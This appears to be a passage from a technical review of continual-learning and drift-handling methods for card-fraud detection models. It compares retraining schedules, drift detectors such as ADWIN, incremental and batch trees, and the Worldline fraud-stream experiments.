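Since rare cases cause the largest losses, one remedy is to train on them more often. Przybył and Stefanowski (2024), in *Improving Online Bagging for Complex Imbalanced Data Streams*, do this by looking at each record's five nearest neighbours among the latest 500 records. In their oversampling version, each tree sees a minority record a random number of times, with the mean

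λ = (majority count / minority count) × (1 + m²/5)

where m is the number of neighbours from the majority class. A minority record surrounded entirely by majority records has m = 5, so it gets six times the weight of one surrounded by its own class. The undersampling version instead reduces the weight of majority records in mixed neighbourhoods. If three of a record's five neighbours belong to the majority, its usual weight is multiplied by (3/5)², or 0.36. A hybrid trains both ensembles and uses whichever has had the better recent G-mean.

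On synthetic streams with several difficulties at once, the hybrid had an average rank of 1.87 by G-mean, ahead of the two neighbourhood methods (2.80 and 2.86) and ordinary undersampling bagging (3.31). A difference of 0.43 was enough for significance. The gain on rare cases alone was less clear, since the neighbourhood oversampling method ranked 1.9 and ordinary oversampling 2.1, when significance required a difference of 2.01. Ranks also don't show how large an improvement is. If isolated cases never recur near the same place, extra training on them can only encourage memorisation.

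The settings would need to change for card payments. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, a window of 500 payments contains one fraud on average. Almost every new fraud would then have five genuine neighbours and get the maximum weight, so the method could not distinguish isolated frauds from those in a dense cluster. The hybrid also uses recent labels to choose between its two ensembles, and if labels arrive a week late, it might choose the one that suited last week's fraud.

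### Does the order of easy and hard tasks matter?

Studies of task order train a network on the same tasks in different sequences and then test it on all of them. Because every sequence contains the same tasks, a difference in the final score cannot come from one sequence containing harder data.

De Lange and colleagues, whose survey also covers replay and distillation, used ten tasks, each with 20 classes of photographs. They ranked the tasks by the accuracy that networks reached on them and trained from easy to hard and from hard to easy. They concluded that order had an insignificant effect overall. Their results for a medium-sized network are less uniform than that suggests:

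| Method | Accuracy, easy to hard | Accuracy, hard to easy | Forgetting, easy to hard | Forgetting, hard to easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain incremental training | 23.3% | 21.2% | 24.9 points | 22.7 points |
| EWC | 34.1% | 41.8% | 13.3 points | 1.5 points |
| Replay with iCaRL | 46.3% | 43.3% | −1.5 points | −0.5 points |
| Separate weights per task (PackNet) | 50.6% | 43.2% | 0 | 0 |

EWC did much better when tasks went from hard to easy, and PackNet did better from easy to hard. No order was best for every method, but this doesn't show that order makes no difference. With only one sequence of each kind, it is also unclear how much of each gap comes from difficulty and how much from which tasks happened to be adjacent.

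Bell and Lawrence (2022), in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, found that task order clearly affected forgetting in small networks trained to sort generated images of striped patterns into two classes. In their first experiment, each of 21 sets had three tasks with the same labelling rule but different patterns, so the tasks differed only by covariate shift. Swapping the last two tasks changed average forgetting by 11 points and average accuracy by 6. In another experiment with six tasks, reordering changed forgetting significantly more than changing only the random seed, which changed it by about half a point.

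They then looked for a good task order. For each pair of tasks, they measured how sharply the old task's loss curved in the direction of the first training step on the new one. To their surprise, sequences with the largest total curvature caused the least forgetting. The gap between the best and worst sequences by this measure was 10.5 points with five tasks of CIFAR-10 photographs and 3.5 points with ten tasks from CIFAR-100. But the favoured sequence beat a random one significantly in only one of four experiments, on handwritten digits. The curvature result agrees with the theoretical advice of Lin and colleagues to put dissimilar tasks next to each other, but not with the experiments of Cao and colleagues.

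Nag, Raghavan and Narayanan (2026), in *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation*, tried all 120 orders of five digit-recognition tasks. A recent replay method with a buffer of 50 images had an average accuracy of 88.5%, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points across orders. EWC had an average accuracy of 79.3%, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. The paper also lists standard deviations of 17 to 24 points for standard methods on CIFAR-100, but elsewhere describes one of these deviations as a per-task figure, so they may overstate how much average accuracy varied.

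To reduce this sensitivity, Nag and colleagues collect tasks in pairs, train on both orders of each pair and keep the better result. They then merge it into a slower-changing model, using the curvature of the old loss to protect what that model has learned. With the replay method, this cut the standard deviation to 1.8 points and average forgetting from 32.0 to 9.8 points, but took about four times the computing time. An operator could try both orders of two daily chunks, but would have to wait for the second chunk before updating.

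Several differences in design could explain why these studies disagree:

- De Lange and colleagues ordered tasks by difficulty, but their tasks were random groups of classes and about equally hard, so the two sequences may not have differed much in the property under test. Bell and Lawrence ordered theirs by how they related to one another.
- De Lange and colleagues gave each task its own output and told the network which task a test image came from. In the two studies that found a strong effect, all tasks shared the same outputs and the network received no such information, so a later task could directly disturb the answers to an earlier one.
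- A standard deviation over 120 orders includes unusually good and bad sequences. A comparison of two orders may miss both.
- Small replay buffers leave more room for order to matter. As Nag and colleagues enlarged the buffer, replay came closer to training on all tasks together, and their method's advantage shrank.

Fraud detection has one shared output and no task labels, so it is closer to the studies that found an effect of task order. However, daily chunks overlap far more than the tasks in these experiments, and the effect was smaller in the longer of Bell and Lawrence's sequences. The practical problem for an operator is evaluation, because a historical payment stream has only one order, and the method that performs best on it might not do so if the same patterns had arrived in a different order.

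### Volume separated from difficulty

Very few experiments vary the amount of data per update while keeping its content the same. In the closest one, by Cao and colleagues, networks forgot more when the tasks were larger, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of later chunks being larger.

A small update can also reduce accuracy on earlier tasks. De Lange and colleagues trained networks on ten groups of species that differed greatly in size. When networks using EWC and two similar methods were trained on the fungi, which had only 645 training images in five classes, accuracy dipped on all four earlier groups. De Lange and colleagues suggest that the networks overfitted this small dataset. But the fungi task was also unusually easy and had the fewest classes, so the dataset's size is only one possible cause. A fraud model that makes many passes over the few frauds from a quiet day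 could run a similar risk.

The synthetic streams do not separate the effect of rarity from that of having fewer examples either. Brzezinski and colleagues kept every stream at 200,000 records and updated after each record, so lowering the minority share from 50% to 1% also cut the number of minority records from 100,000 to 2,000. A payment stream that doubles in volume at a constant fraud rate supplies more frauds without making them rarer. To isolate the effect of volume, an experimenter would have to double the records in each later chunk while keeping their mix fixed, train once with twice as many steps and once with the original number, and then rescore the old chunks.

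## Controlled comparisons of updating, retraining and reusing old models

After a stream changes, an operator can keep updating the current model, retrain it, or reuse something learned earlier. Several studies from 2026 compare these choices. Their results seem to contradict one another, mainly because the studies differ in how often they allow retraining and how soon labels arrive. Again, most of them score models only on incoming records.

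### A test of retraining schedules

In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) ran 3,933 simulations in which an operator could retrain a model only 5, 10 or 20 times over a stream. Each replacement took between 3 and 2,050 records to train and deploy. During that time, the old model kept making predictions and no other retraining could start.

The model is always a logistic regression. In one mode it also takes a small gradient step after every record, and in the other it stays frozen between retrainings. Dasari compared never retraining with three policies:

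- Periodic retraining spreads the allowed retrainings evenly over the stream.
- An error trigger retrains the model when its error rate over the last 200 records exceeds a threshold, which was 27% on the synthetic data.
- A drift trigger retrains it when ADWIN, a statistical change detector, reports a change in the error rate.

The synthetic streams have 10,000 records, and their labelling rule starts to change at record 5,000. A gradual drift is spread over 1,000 records, and a recurring one switches between two rules every 1,000 records. Dasari also built streams of 50,000 records from LUFlow, which labels network traffic as malicious or benign, and from LendingClub, which records whether borrowers repaid their loans. These streams join data from different periods, with the same three artificial drifts added.

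The table gives average accuracy after the drift.

| Data | Model between retrainings | Periodic | Error trigger | ADWIN trigger | Never retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Updated | 77.1% | 77.2% | 77.2% | 77.4% |
| Synthetic | Frozen | 65.8% | 61.1% | 58.1% | 50.5% |
| LUFlow | Updated | 95.7% | 96.2% | 96.1% | 96.0% |
| LUFlow | Frozen | 84.4% | 75.8% | 71.2% | 28.7% |
| LendingClub | Updated | 70.2% | 71.3% | 70.4% | 71.5% |
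| LendingClub | Frozen | 70.4% | 66.7% | 69.2% | 48.9% |

Dasari called a difference practically significant if it exceeded two percentage points and was large relative to its variation between runs. None of 54 comparisons between policies met this standard when the model was updated after every record, but 44 of 54 did when the model was frozen.

The updated model had usually adapted by the time a retrained replacement was ready. On LendingClub, adding periodic retraining slightly lowered the updated model's accuracy. Dasari attributes this to the replacements losing older knowledge because they learned from a small buffer of recent records. On the same data, a frozen model with periodic retraining did about as well as an updated one. Updating helped much more on the other two datasets, but the comparison is uneven because the updated model learns from every record, while the frozen one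 learns only when it is retrained, at most 20 times.

Some of these drifts were also extreme, and payments rarely change that much. A model that is right 28.7% of the time on a two-class task would be right 71.3% of the time if all its answers were reversed.

### Why the fixed schedule won

The ranking of the policies for a frozen model depended on the type of drift, as these results from the synthetic streams show.

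| Drift | Periodic | Error trigger | ADWIN trigger | Never retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 70.3% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 48.9% |
| Gradual | 71.2% | 61.4% | 55.2% | 50.1% |
| Recurring | 56.0% | 60.1% | 57.8% | 52.5% |

The error trigger used between 66% and 77% of its retrainings before the drift. When retraining was fast, it retrained an average of 11.7 times before the drift and never after it. Chance alone could explain these early retrainings. The error rate before the drift was about 23.8%, with a standard deviation of about 3 points when measured over 200 independent records. The 27% threshold is one standard deviation higher, so about one window in seven would exceed it without any drift. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this threshold than against error triggers in general.

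Under abrupt drift, the error trigger's accuracy rose from 49.3% with fast retraining to 71.7% when each retraining took 520 records. The delay happened to help because an unfinished retraining blocked further false alarms, which saved some of the allowance for later. At that speed, the trigger did slightly better than the fixed schedule, which stayed within about a point of 70.3%.

The schedule has its own weakness when retraining is slow. With 20 retrainings in 10,000 records, one is due every 500, so if each takes as long as 520 records take to arrive, every second one has to be skipped. An operator can avoid this by keeping the total time for training and deployment below the interval between scheduled retrainings.

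Under recurring drift, the error trigger led by 4.1 points, but the lead was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A trigger may help here because it responds soon after accuracy falls, whereas a scheduled retraining may come just before the next switch. The lead did not carry over to the real data. On LendingClub, the schedule led under all three types of drift. On LUFlow, the averages imply about 75% for both the schedule and ADWIN under recurring drift, and 72% for the error trigger.

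### How ADWIN detects a change

A detector with a fixed window has to compromise, because a short window reacts quickly but is noisy. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed ADWIN to choose the length itself. When it monitors a classifier, it keeps a window of recent outcomes, with 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. It tries different ways of splitting the window into an older part with n₀ outcomes and a newer part with n₁, and compares their error rates. It reports a change and drops the older part if they differ by more than

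ε = √[½ (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) ln(4n/δ)]

where n is the total number of outcomes and δ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step. While nothing changes, the window grows, ε shrinks and ADWIN can detect smaller differences.

Under gradual drift, Dasari's ADWIN trigger used only 30% of its retrainings even with a frozen model, although *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) describes ADWIN as widely considered the gold standard for error-based triggers because it handles both abrupt and gradual drift. Dasari's settings, a window of 500 outcomes and δ = 0.002, probably explain this. If the window can't grow beyond 500, the formula requires the error rates in its two halves to differ by 23.5 points. An abrupt drift raised the frozen model's error rate by about 27 points, just above that threshold. In the middle of a gradual drift, the two halves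 would differ by only about 7 points.

A window without that limit would probably have detected the gradual drift too, but later. Once the change was complete and another 500 records had arrived, ADWIN could have compared those with the previous 6,000. It would then have needed a difference of about 13 points to signal drift, and the actual difference would have been about 25.

Other tests also found that detectors tuned to avoid false alarms miss real changes. *What Changed?* (2026) calibrated several detectors to raise no alarms on streams without drift. ADWIN then missed 60% of the drifts in SEA, a standard synthetic benchmark. All the error-based detectors that could be calibrated this way still raised alarms when only the features had shifted, a case in which the paper treats retraining as the wrong response.

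Incremental updating makes a trigger even less useful, because it removes the errors that would set the trigger off. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) ran change detectors alongside an adaptive random forest. Ordinary learning in the forest's existing trees removed 98.6% of the extra errors after a drift. A detector that adds up errors over time detected 92% of the drifts that initially raised the error rate by 33 percentage points, but only 4% of those that raised it by 50, because the forest adapted faster to the larger change. ADWIN, which compares windows instead, missed fewer than 5% of strong drifts when it checked after every record.

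### False alarms on fraud data

Dasari also considered IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of 590,000 transactions with 428 features and a fraud rate of 3.5%, but it failed the screening. Between the two halves of the data, 190 features had shifted significantly (p < 0.001), yet performance did not fall consistently. With 295,000 transactions in each half, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that Dasari used can flag a gap of only half a percentage point between the two cumulative distributions. A trigger based on feature shifts could therefore have led to many retrainings with no loss of performance to repair.

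ADWIN did badly on the same data, using its whole allowance on false alarms before the midpoint in 51 of 54 calibration runs. Dasari blames the class imbalance for making the errors volatile, but rarity can't be the whole explanation, since independent errors at a rate of a few percent vary less than those at 24%. ADWIN's false-alarm guarantee assumes independent outcomes with a constant average, but frauds tend to come in bursts, for example when a thief uses one card several times. Models retrained on a small buffer with few frauds may also have been unstable. Some of the alarms counted as false may have been correct, because a real stream can change before its midpoint.

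The overall error rate is a weak signal of missed fraud. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, a fall in recall from 60% to 30% raises the error rate by only 0.06 percentage points, which a small change in false positives could hide. On three versions of a bank-account fraud benchmark, Minato and colleagues found almost no jump in the error rate at the marked change points, and ADWIN's detection score was zero. Monitoring recall and specificity separately, as Prati and de Faria do, would give a clearer signal, but it would still come late.

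### When retraining has a price

In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) represent the cost of retraining as a penalty α for each retraining, rather than as a fixed allowance. They add these penalties to the model's error rates over time and try to minimise the total. Their method uses the records of a few earlier models to forecast the errors of both the current model and possible replacements. It retrains only if doing so lowers the forecast total, with a margin for uncertainty.

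This method had the lowest average cost across a range of retraining prices on six of seven datasets. On a stream of electricity prices, it retrained an average of 2.5 times when the retraining price, α, was 0.1 and 0.1 times when α was 0.9. ADWIN retrained about once in both cases because it doesn't factor in the retraining price.

In Regol and colleagues' tests, unlike Dasari's, the stricter of two ADWIN settings cost less than periodic retraining on six of the seven datasets, mostly by small margins. This is probably partly because Regol and colleagues count each unused retraining as a saving, whereas ADWIN gains nothing by leaving retrainings unused under Dasari's fixed allowance. Regol and colleagues' version of ADWIN also monitored the labels instead of the model's errors.

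### Batch trees against incremental trees

Dasari advises updating incrementally where possible. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) conclude in *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* that retraining is usually better if the operator can store data. They compared single decision trees on 24 real or partly real streams. Incremental Hoeffding trees learned from each record right after predicting it. They retrained batch trees from scratch every 50 records, using the latest 50, 100, 250 or 500 records or all records so far.

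The batch tree with 500 records had a higher average kappa than a plain Hoeffding tree on 22 of the 24 streams. It won on 17 streams and tied on one against a Hoeffding tree that restarted whenever the drift detector DDM raised an alarm.

Incremental trees did best on three streams where neighbouring records often share a label. On the stream of outdoor objects, repeating the previous label gave a kappa of 0.88, higher than any tree achieved. Gower-Winter and Krempl then restricted the tree with DDM to updating every 50 records, like the batch trees. Its kappa fell from 0.63 to 0.19 on the outdoor objects, from 0.61 to 0.45 on electricity prices and from 0.42 to 0.07 on forest cover. Much of its success had come from very recent labels, which a fraud model doesn't get.

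Ensembles of trees usually outperform single trees, but they also depend on fresh labels. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) compared two incremental forests with two batch forests on 11 streams. When the incremental forests learned after every record, one of them was the most accurate on seven streams. When all four forests followed the same update schedule, a batch forest was the most accurate on all 11.

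The designs of the two main studies go a long way towards explaining their different conclusions.

| | Dasari | Gower-Winter and Krempl |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | Logistic regression | Single decision trees |
| Incremental updates | After every record | After every record |
| Retraining | 5 to 20 times per stream | Every 50 records |
| Wait for the new model | 3 to 2,050 records | None |
| Data for retraining | A recent buffer | The latest 50 to 500 records, or all |

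The retraining allowance probably matters most. Even Dasari's largest allowance permits only one retraining per 500 records on the synthetic streams, whereas the batch trees were retrained every 50 records. Dasari's frozen models were therefore out of date for long periods.

The gap between updating and retraining also depends on the learning algorithm. Updated and retrained logistic regressions have the same kind of decision boundary, so an updated model can end up close to a retrained one. A Hoeffding tree needs enough statistical evidence before each split, while a batch tree is built from scratch using stored records. Some of the batch trees' advantage may therefore come from better tree building.

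Batch trees trained on 500 records ranked far better on average than those trained on 50, but keeping every record could make them worse. On a stream of insect data with recurring conditions, kappa was 0.56 with the latest 500 records and 0.28 with all of them, probably because old and new records conflicted.

Gower-Winter and Krempl's own method, the time neutralising tree, is designed to remove such contradictions. During training, it treats arrival time as an extra feature. Where time separates the classes clearly better than any other feature, the tree discards older records whose class mix differs from the newest records', but it can restore them in a later retraining. With 500 records, it reached 0.60 on the insect stream and had the best average rank of all the trees. They acknowledge that it keeps outdated records if the classes trade places but their shares stay the same. For example,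 fraud might move from one kind of purchase to another while remaining at 0.2% of payments. A window of 500 payments would also be far too short for fraud that rare.

Neither study matches the situation of a bank that updates its model daily from week-old labels. Dasari notes that label delay and nonlinear learners were not tested. Each real dataset also supplied only three stream configurations, too few for reliable significance tests. Daily retraining was so quick in the Worldline experiments that computing time alone would not limit a bank to the allowance of 20 retrainings a year, but the work of validating and approving each new model might.

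### Recalling a stored context

*Recall or Relearn?* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) examines when it is useful to keep examples of an old pattern in case it returns. The model, TabPFN, predicts 100 records at a time from a context of labelled examples, and the new labels arrive one batch later.

Their method, MICE, keeps up to 12 stored contexts of at most 1,000 records each. It starts a new segment of the stream when the error rate changes, or after about 500 records if it detects no change. If an existing context predicts a segment almost as well as the segment's own records do, MICE merges the two. Otherwise, it stores the segment separately. For each new batch, it gives the most weight to the stored context or recent window that best predicted the last labelled batch. A slower weighting step limits the loss if this choice is poor.

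The benefit of recall is the relearning it saves. Suppose the old pattern returns for J batches of B records. If a* is the accuracy with the stored context and a(n) the accuracy after relearning from n new records, then

average gain = (1/J) × sum of max(0, a* − a(jB)) for j = 1 to J − 1

plus a small term for the first batch, which the model has to predict before it has any labels from the returning pattern. For example, suppose the stored context gives 90% accuracy, and relearning gives 60%, 70%, 80% and 85% after one to four batches and 90% from then on. The differences add up to 65 points. If the pattern lasts five batches, the average gain is 13 points, but if it lasts 20, the gain is only about 3.

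Recall helps most when a pattern is slow to relearn and returns only briefly. In Wu and colleagues' synthetic streams, TabPFN could learn some patterns from 50 records but needed more than 1,000 for others. Learning curves measured in advance ranked the gains from recall well. Compared with a policy that empties the context after each detected drift, the predicted gain for the slowest pattern in the shortest blocks was 10.4 points, and the observed gain was 8.6. On six standard generators, where about 200 records were enough to relearn a pattern, the gain was only 0.1 points.

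A stored context also has to contain mostly one pattern. When Wu and colleagues moved the pattern changes to 200 records into each fixed 500-record segment, a gain of 3.1 points became a loss of 3.7. Realigning the segments restored the gain. The boundaries are unknown in practice, but cutting the stream at detected changes worked almost as well, and MICE beat the emptying policy on 70 of 72 new synthetic streams.

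The gains on 29 real streams were smaller. MICE averaged 83.8% accuracy, compared with 83.3% for a window of the latest 1,000 records. A version with fixed segments took 1.07 seconds per batch on a graphics processor. A plain window of 3,000 records took 0.42 seconds and was more accurate on 21 of the 29 streams. MICE still had a slightly higher average because it did much better on a few streams with sharp drifts. At 1.07 seconds per batch, 330,000 payments would take about an hour.

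MICE would need changes to work on card fraud. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, most batches of 100 payments contain no fraud, so the last batch gives little evidence of which fraud pattern has returned. MICE merges a segment into a stored context if that context adds no more than two percentage points of error. A context that misses every fraud adds only 0.2 points, so MICE would probably merge quite different fraud patterns.

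MICE also cannot recognise a returning pattern until labels arrive. If labels take a week, it can benefit from stored examples for only the last three days of a ten-day campaign. For patterns tied to a known date, such as a holiday, an operator could restore the stored examples in advance.

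## Card payments replayed day by day: the Worldline studies

Researchers in Brussels and Milan, working with Worldline, replayed recorded payments to measure how much a fraud model gains from investigators' quick labels and from the far more numerous labels that arrive later. On each simulated day, the model ranked the new payments and then learned only from labels the company would have had by that date.

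### Investigators' labels and late labels

In their 2015 paper, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues retrained random forests every day. Each forest immediately received the true labels of the 100 payments it ranked riskiest that day, and received all other labels a week later. On the 2013 data, a forest trained only on the last week's 700 immediately labelled payments had a precision of 60.9% in its top 100. A forest trained on 16 days of delayed labels, covering millions of payments, reached 54.0%. Training one forest on both kinds of label gave 56.3%, but training a separate forest on each kind and averaging their fraud probabilities gave 69.7%.

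The way the pooled forest balances its classes probably explains part of this. Each tree is trained on all the frauds and a random sample of about as many genuine payments. At 160,000 payments a day, that sample contains about one genuine payment in 500. The separate forest keeps all of the week's 300 or so false alarms, the genuine payments that look most like fraud, while each tree in the pooled forest gets fewer than one of them on average.

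In the later paper, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues repeated the comparison on 54.8 million payments from 2014–15 and also calculated precision by card. AUC in the table is the probability that a classifier ranks a random fraud above a random genuine payment.

| Labels used for training | Precision by payment | Precision by card | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds, in separate forests | 77% | 37% | 0.94 |
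| Investigators' labels only | 73% | 32% | 0.87 |
| Every recent label at once (unrealistic) | 63% | 30% | 0.96 |
| Both kinds, pooled | 61% | 25% | 0.91 |
| Late labels only | 57% | 25% | 0.94 |

The forest that received every label at once still performed much worse than the separate forests, so fresh labels alone don't explain their advantage. Training on the hardest cases seems to help at the top of the ranking but not further down, where the forest trained on investigators' labels has the worst AUC of all. A study that reports only AUC could therefore favour a model that gives investigators worse alerts.

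Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also tried to correct for the investigators' skewed choice of cards by giving less weight to the kinds of payment investigators were most likely to check. Card-level precision fell from 32% to 26%. The correction reduces the influence of risky payments, whose ranking matters most. However, the weighted version also used a different type of random forest, so the weights may not account for the whole drop.

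One test of adaptation joined non-consecutive months, creating an abrupt change in the middle of each of ten short streams. Relative to its earlier value, card-level precision fell by 7.7% with separate forests and by 12.5% with only late labels.

Regular retraining on late labels added surprisingly little. In a run with a 15-day label delay, a model that was never updated had a card-level precision of 23% on the 2014–15 data, and daily retraining on late labels raised this to 24%. Adding a separate forest for investigators' labels raised it to 38%. (The text at one point has the static model outperforming the retrained one, but the scores and ranks show the reverse.)

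None of these experiments rescored old payments, so they do not measure forgetting, but they do suggest that month-old examples were still useful. When the forest trained on investigators' labels used 30 days of data instead of 15, its card-level precision rose from 32% to 36% in 2014–15 and from 32% to 35% in 2013.

### Daily retraining against daily updating

The two studies by Lebichot and colleagues leave out investigators' quick labels and train only on late ones. Both use the same extract of about 50 million online purchases over 153 days, with 23 features per payment and a fraud rate of 0.201%. The initial model trains on the first 61 days. The next seven days are left as a gap to represent the label delay, the following 15 are used to choose settings, and the last 70 are used for testing. All the supervised models use the dense neural network that Worldline had in production, but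 its exact design is confidential.

In 2021, Lebichot and colleagues compared static, retrained and incremental versions of this network. They averaged the scores over the test days and five training runs.

| Policy | AUPRC | Pr@100 | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 6.71% | 20.44% | – |
| Retrained every 30 days | 6.53% | 20.18% | 91.48 |
| Retrained daily | 10.03% | 22.76% | 95.45 |
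| Updated every 30 days | 9.70% | 23.32% | 41.82 |
| Updated every 7 days | 10.29% | 23.00% | 9.64 |
| Updated daily | 10.20% | 23.18% | 0.50 |

Daily updating and daily retraining were statistically equivalent in AUPRC. An autoencoder, which looks for unusual payments without using fraud labels, reached only 2.62%.

If drift made the static model worse, a model rebuilt every 30 days should have done better, but it scored slightly lower. Infrequent updates can't be the reason, because an incremental model updated just as rarely scored 9.70%. That model gets a separate final round of training on its newest month, which may help, but the paper doesn't explain the result. It is therefore unsafe to attribute the whole gap between the static and daily models to drift.

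The fraud rate does not seem to explain the ranking. It varied between 0.095% and 0.335% from day to day, so Lebichot and colleagues also used a calibrated AUPRC that removes its effect. If π is the day's fraud rate and π₀ a fixed reference rate, calibration changes the precision at each threshold to

calibrated precision = TP / (TP + c × FP), where c = π(1 − π₀) / [π₀(1 − π)]

Here TP is the number of frauds flagged and FP the number of false alarms. On a day when the fraud rate is half the reference rate, c is about 0.5, so each false alarm counts as half. A model with 30 frauds and 70 false alarms would have a calibrated precision of 30/65, or 46%, instead of 30%. The statistical tests led to the same conclusions with and without calibration.

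### Ensembles that helped and ensembles that failed

Lebichot and colleagues then averaged ten incremental networks and tried several ways to make them differ.

| Ensemble of ten networks | AUPRC | Pr@100 | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 11.07% | 24.40% | 14.78 |
| Each network skips random days | 11.15% | 24.65% | 10.79 |
| Most similar networks reset, by rank correlation | 7.70% | 19.46% | 47.07 |
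| Most similar networks reset, by cosine similarity | 8.31% | 20.06% | 48.00 |
| Fixed random layers added | 9.41% | 21.28% | 65.65 |
| Negative correlation | 11.61% | 26.22% | 21.34 |

Each day, the two resetting methods picked at least one network whose predictions were most like the others' and replaced it with a new, untrained one. The new network differed from the rest, but it lacked the 61 days of initial training and every update since. If one network in ten is replaced each day, a network lasts about ten days on average. Despite daily updates, these ensembles found fewer fraudulent cards in the top 100 than the static model did. The old training clearly had value, but the experiment can't show whether that value came from particular fraud patterns or simply from having seen more data.

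Adding fixed random layers in front of each network also made it less accurate than a single incremental network. The layers gave each network a different view of the payments, but probably made the useful features harder to learn.

Another variant, meant to undo covariate shift, replaced each new feature value with the value at the same percentile in the initial two months. If a typical purchase rose from €40 to €50, a new €50 purchase would be treated as a €40 one. This made almost no difference to any ensemble. The negative correlation ensemble had an AUPRC of 11.63% with the correction and 11.61% without it. Shifts in single features were therefore probably not the main problem, though the correction would not have addressed changes in how features combine.

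The code and main dataset are private, so Lebichot and colleagues repeated the main comparisons on a public two-day extract from an older part of the Worldline stream. They trained on the first day and updated every hour on the second, averaging ten runs. The methods followed the same general trend as on the private data. But one day of updates is too short to test whether a model still detects the kinds of fraud it learned a month earlier. The extract also has no card identifiers, so the only score was ROC AUC, which had ranked Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' classifiers differently from top-alert precision.

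### Thirteen methods on the same stream

The 2024 study by Lebichot and colleagues added the standard remedies for forgetting. Each continual learning method updated the network once a day. The times cover the whole stream.

| Method | Pr@100 | AUPRC | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative correlation, ensemble | 26.24% | 11.66% | 126 min |
| Frozen layers, ensemble | 25.36% | 11.28% | 89 min |
| Frozen layers | 25.03% | 10.92% | 18 min |
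| Generative replay, ensemble | 24.32% | 10.05% | 71 min |
| Incremental, ensemble | 24.28% | 11.20% | 106 min |
| EWC | 24.19% | 10.59% | 657 min |
| Generative replay | 24.03% | 10.16% | 23 min |
| Moment matching, ensemble | 24.02% | 10.72% | 249 min |
| Experience replay | 23.38% | 9.54% | 20 min |
| Moment matching | 23.15% | 9.90% | 31 min |
| Incremental | 23.04% | 10.31% | 19 min |
| Retrained daily | 22.64% | 10.11% | 182 min |
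| Static | 20.54% | 6.97% | 0 |

Each additional percentage point in Pr@100 means one more fraudulent card found per day. Over the 70 test days, the negative correlation ensemble found about 220 more fraudulent cards than the plain incremental network.

Lebichot and colleagues conclude that ensembles outperform single networks, but the gain varies by method. Averaging ten plain incremental networks added 1.24 points of Pr@100. Averaging networks with frozen layers added only 0.33 points and took five times as long as using one. With generative replay, averaging slightly lowered AUPRC. A single network with frozen layers was more accurate on average than the ensemble of ten plain networks and took about a sixth of the time.

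Replaying real old payments during updates raised Pr@100 by 0.34 points over plain updating but lowered AUPRC by 0.77. It slightly improved the top alerts but made the overall ranking worse.

In the significance tests, the negative correlation, frozen and incremental ensembles were in the best group on both scores. The group also included the generative replay ensemble on Pr@100 and the moment matching ensemble on AUPRC. The single frozen network was not in the best group, even though its average Pr@100 was higher than the incremental ensemble's. The tests use daily ranks, so this could happen if the single network was slightly worse than the incremental ensemble on most days but much better on a few.

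### Which methods kept their accuracy on old payments

Lebichot and colleagues ranked stability separately, using regret, the relative fall in a model's score on a day's payments since it learned their labels. From least to most forgetting, the order was roughly:

1. Moment matching, single and ensemble
2. Experience replay and generative replay
3. Frozen layers, single and ensemble
4. Negative correlation
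5. Plain incremental updating, single and ensemble
6. EWC

The paper reports average ranks, not the size of the regrets, so the accuracy gap between the top and bottom of this list is unclear. Ensembles ranked close to their single-model counterparts. Averaging ten networks made the alerts more accurate but hardly changed how fast the model forgot.

Moment matching is stable because each new day changes its averaged weights less and less. This eventually became a drawback, and its regrets were worse near the end of the stream than at the beginning. It was also slow to benefit from new data. With a single network, it beat plain updating by only 0.11 points of Pr@100.

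Replay's high rank is unsurprising because it kept old payments in the training data. Generated payments worked about as well as real ones, which Lebichot and colleagues take as a sign that their generator produces realistic transactions. The result is too weak to support that conclusion, because even crude synthetic payments might stabilise a model by reducing the influence of the newest chunk. Generated payments also gave a higher Pr@100 than real ones, which accurate imitation alone would not explain.

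Freezing protects the features the network learned from the initial 61 days, which contain about 40,000 frauds, compared with about 650 in an average daily chunk. Lebichot and colleagues found that some chunks worsened the plain incremental network's predictions for a long time. Later chunks could correct the frozen network's last layer more quickly.

The static network lost accuracy, but retraining only its last layer more than made up for the loss. Features learned up to three months earlier must therefore have captured most of the useful information in the new payments. A longer stream, or fraud that depended on something those features missed, would be a harder test.

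Negative correlation was the most accurate method because it kept the ten networks from making the same mistakes, so more of their errors cancelled out in the average. But all ten networks trained on every new chunk, and the method did nothing to protect old patterns. It still ranked above plain updating for stability, perhaps because some networks retained patterns that others forgot.

Because Worldline puts Pr@100 first and stability second, Lebichot and colleagues judged the frozen ensemble the best compromise. This choice depends on treating Pr@100 values of 25.36% and 26.24% as similar. That is consistent with the statistical test, but if the difference is real, the frozen ensemble would have missed about 60 more fraudulent cards over the test period. Whether the added stability justifies that loss depends on how often old fraud patterns return, which the study did not measure.

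The stability ranking may also partly reflect how much each model memorises individual payments, because moment matching, replay and frozen layers all limit how closely the model can fit a new chunk.

### The surprising result for EWC

In the study, EWC learned faster than plain updating and was less stable. It should have done the opposite, because it penalises changes to weights that matter for old data. Its Pr@100 on new payments was 1.15 points higher than that of plain updating, and its regrets were the largest of all. Its accuracy on a day's payments peaked just after it learned their labels and then dropped sharply.

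Lebichot and colleagues attribute this to tuning. They tried nine penalty strengths from λ = 10⁻⁶ to 10⁶ and kept λ = 0.01, which gave the best Pr@100 on the 15 validation days. Selecting on precision rewards quick learning, and the validation period was too short to show much forgetting. With a seven-day gap, only 28 combinations of test day and later model fall in the region that measures regret, and none extends more than a week beyond the reference score. A stronger penalty might well have moved EWC up the stability ranking and lowered its precision, but the paper does not report regrets for other values of λ.

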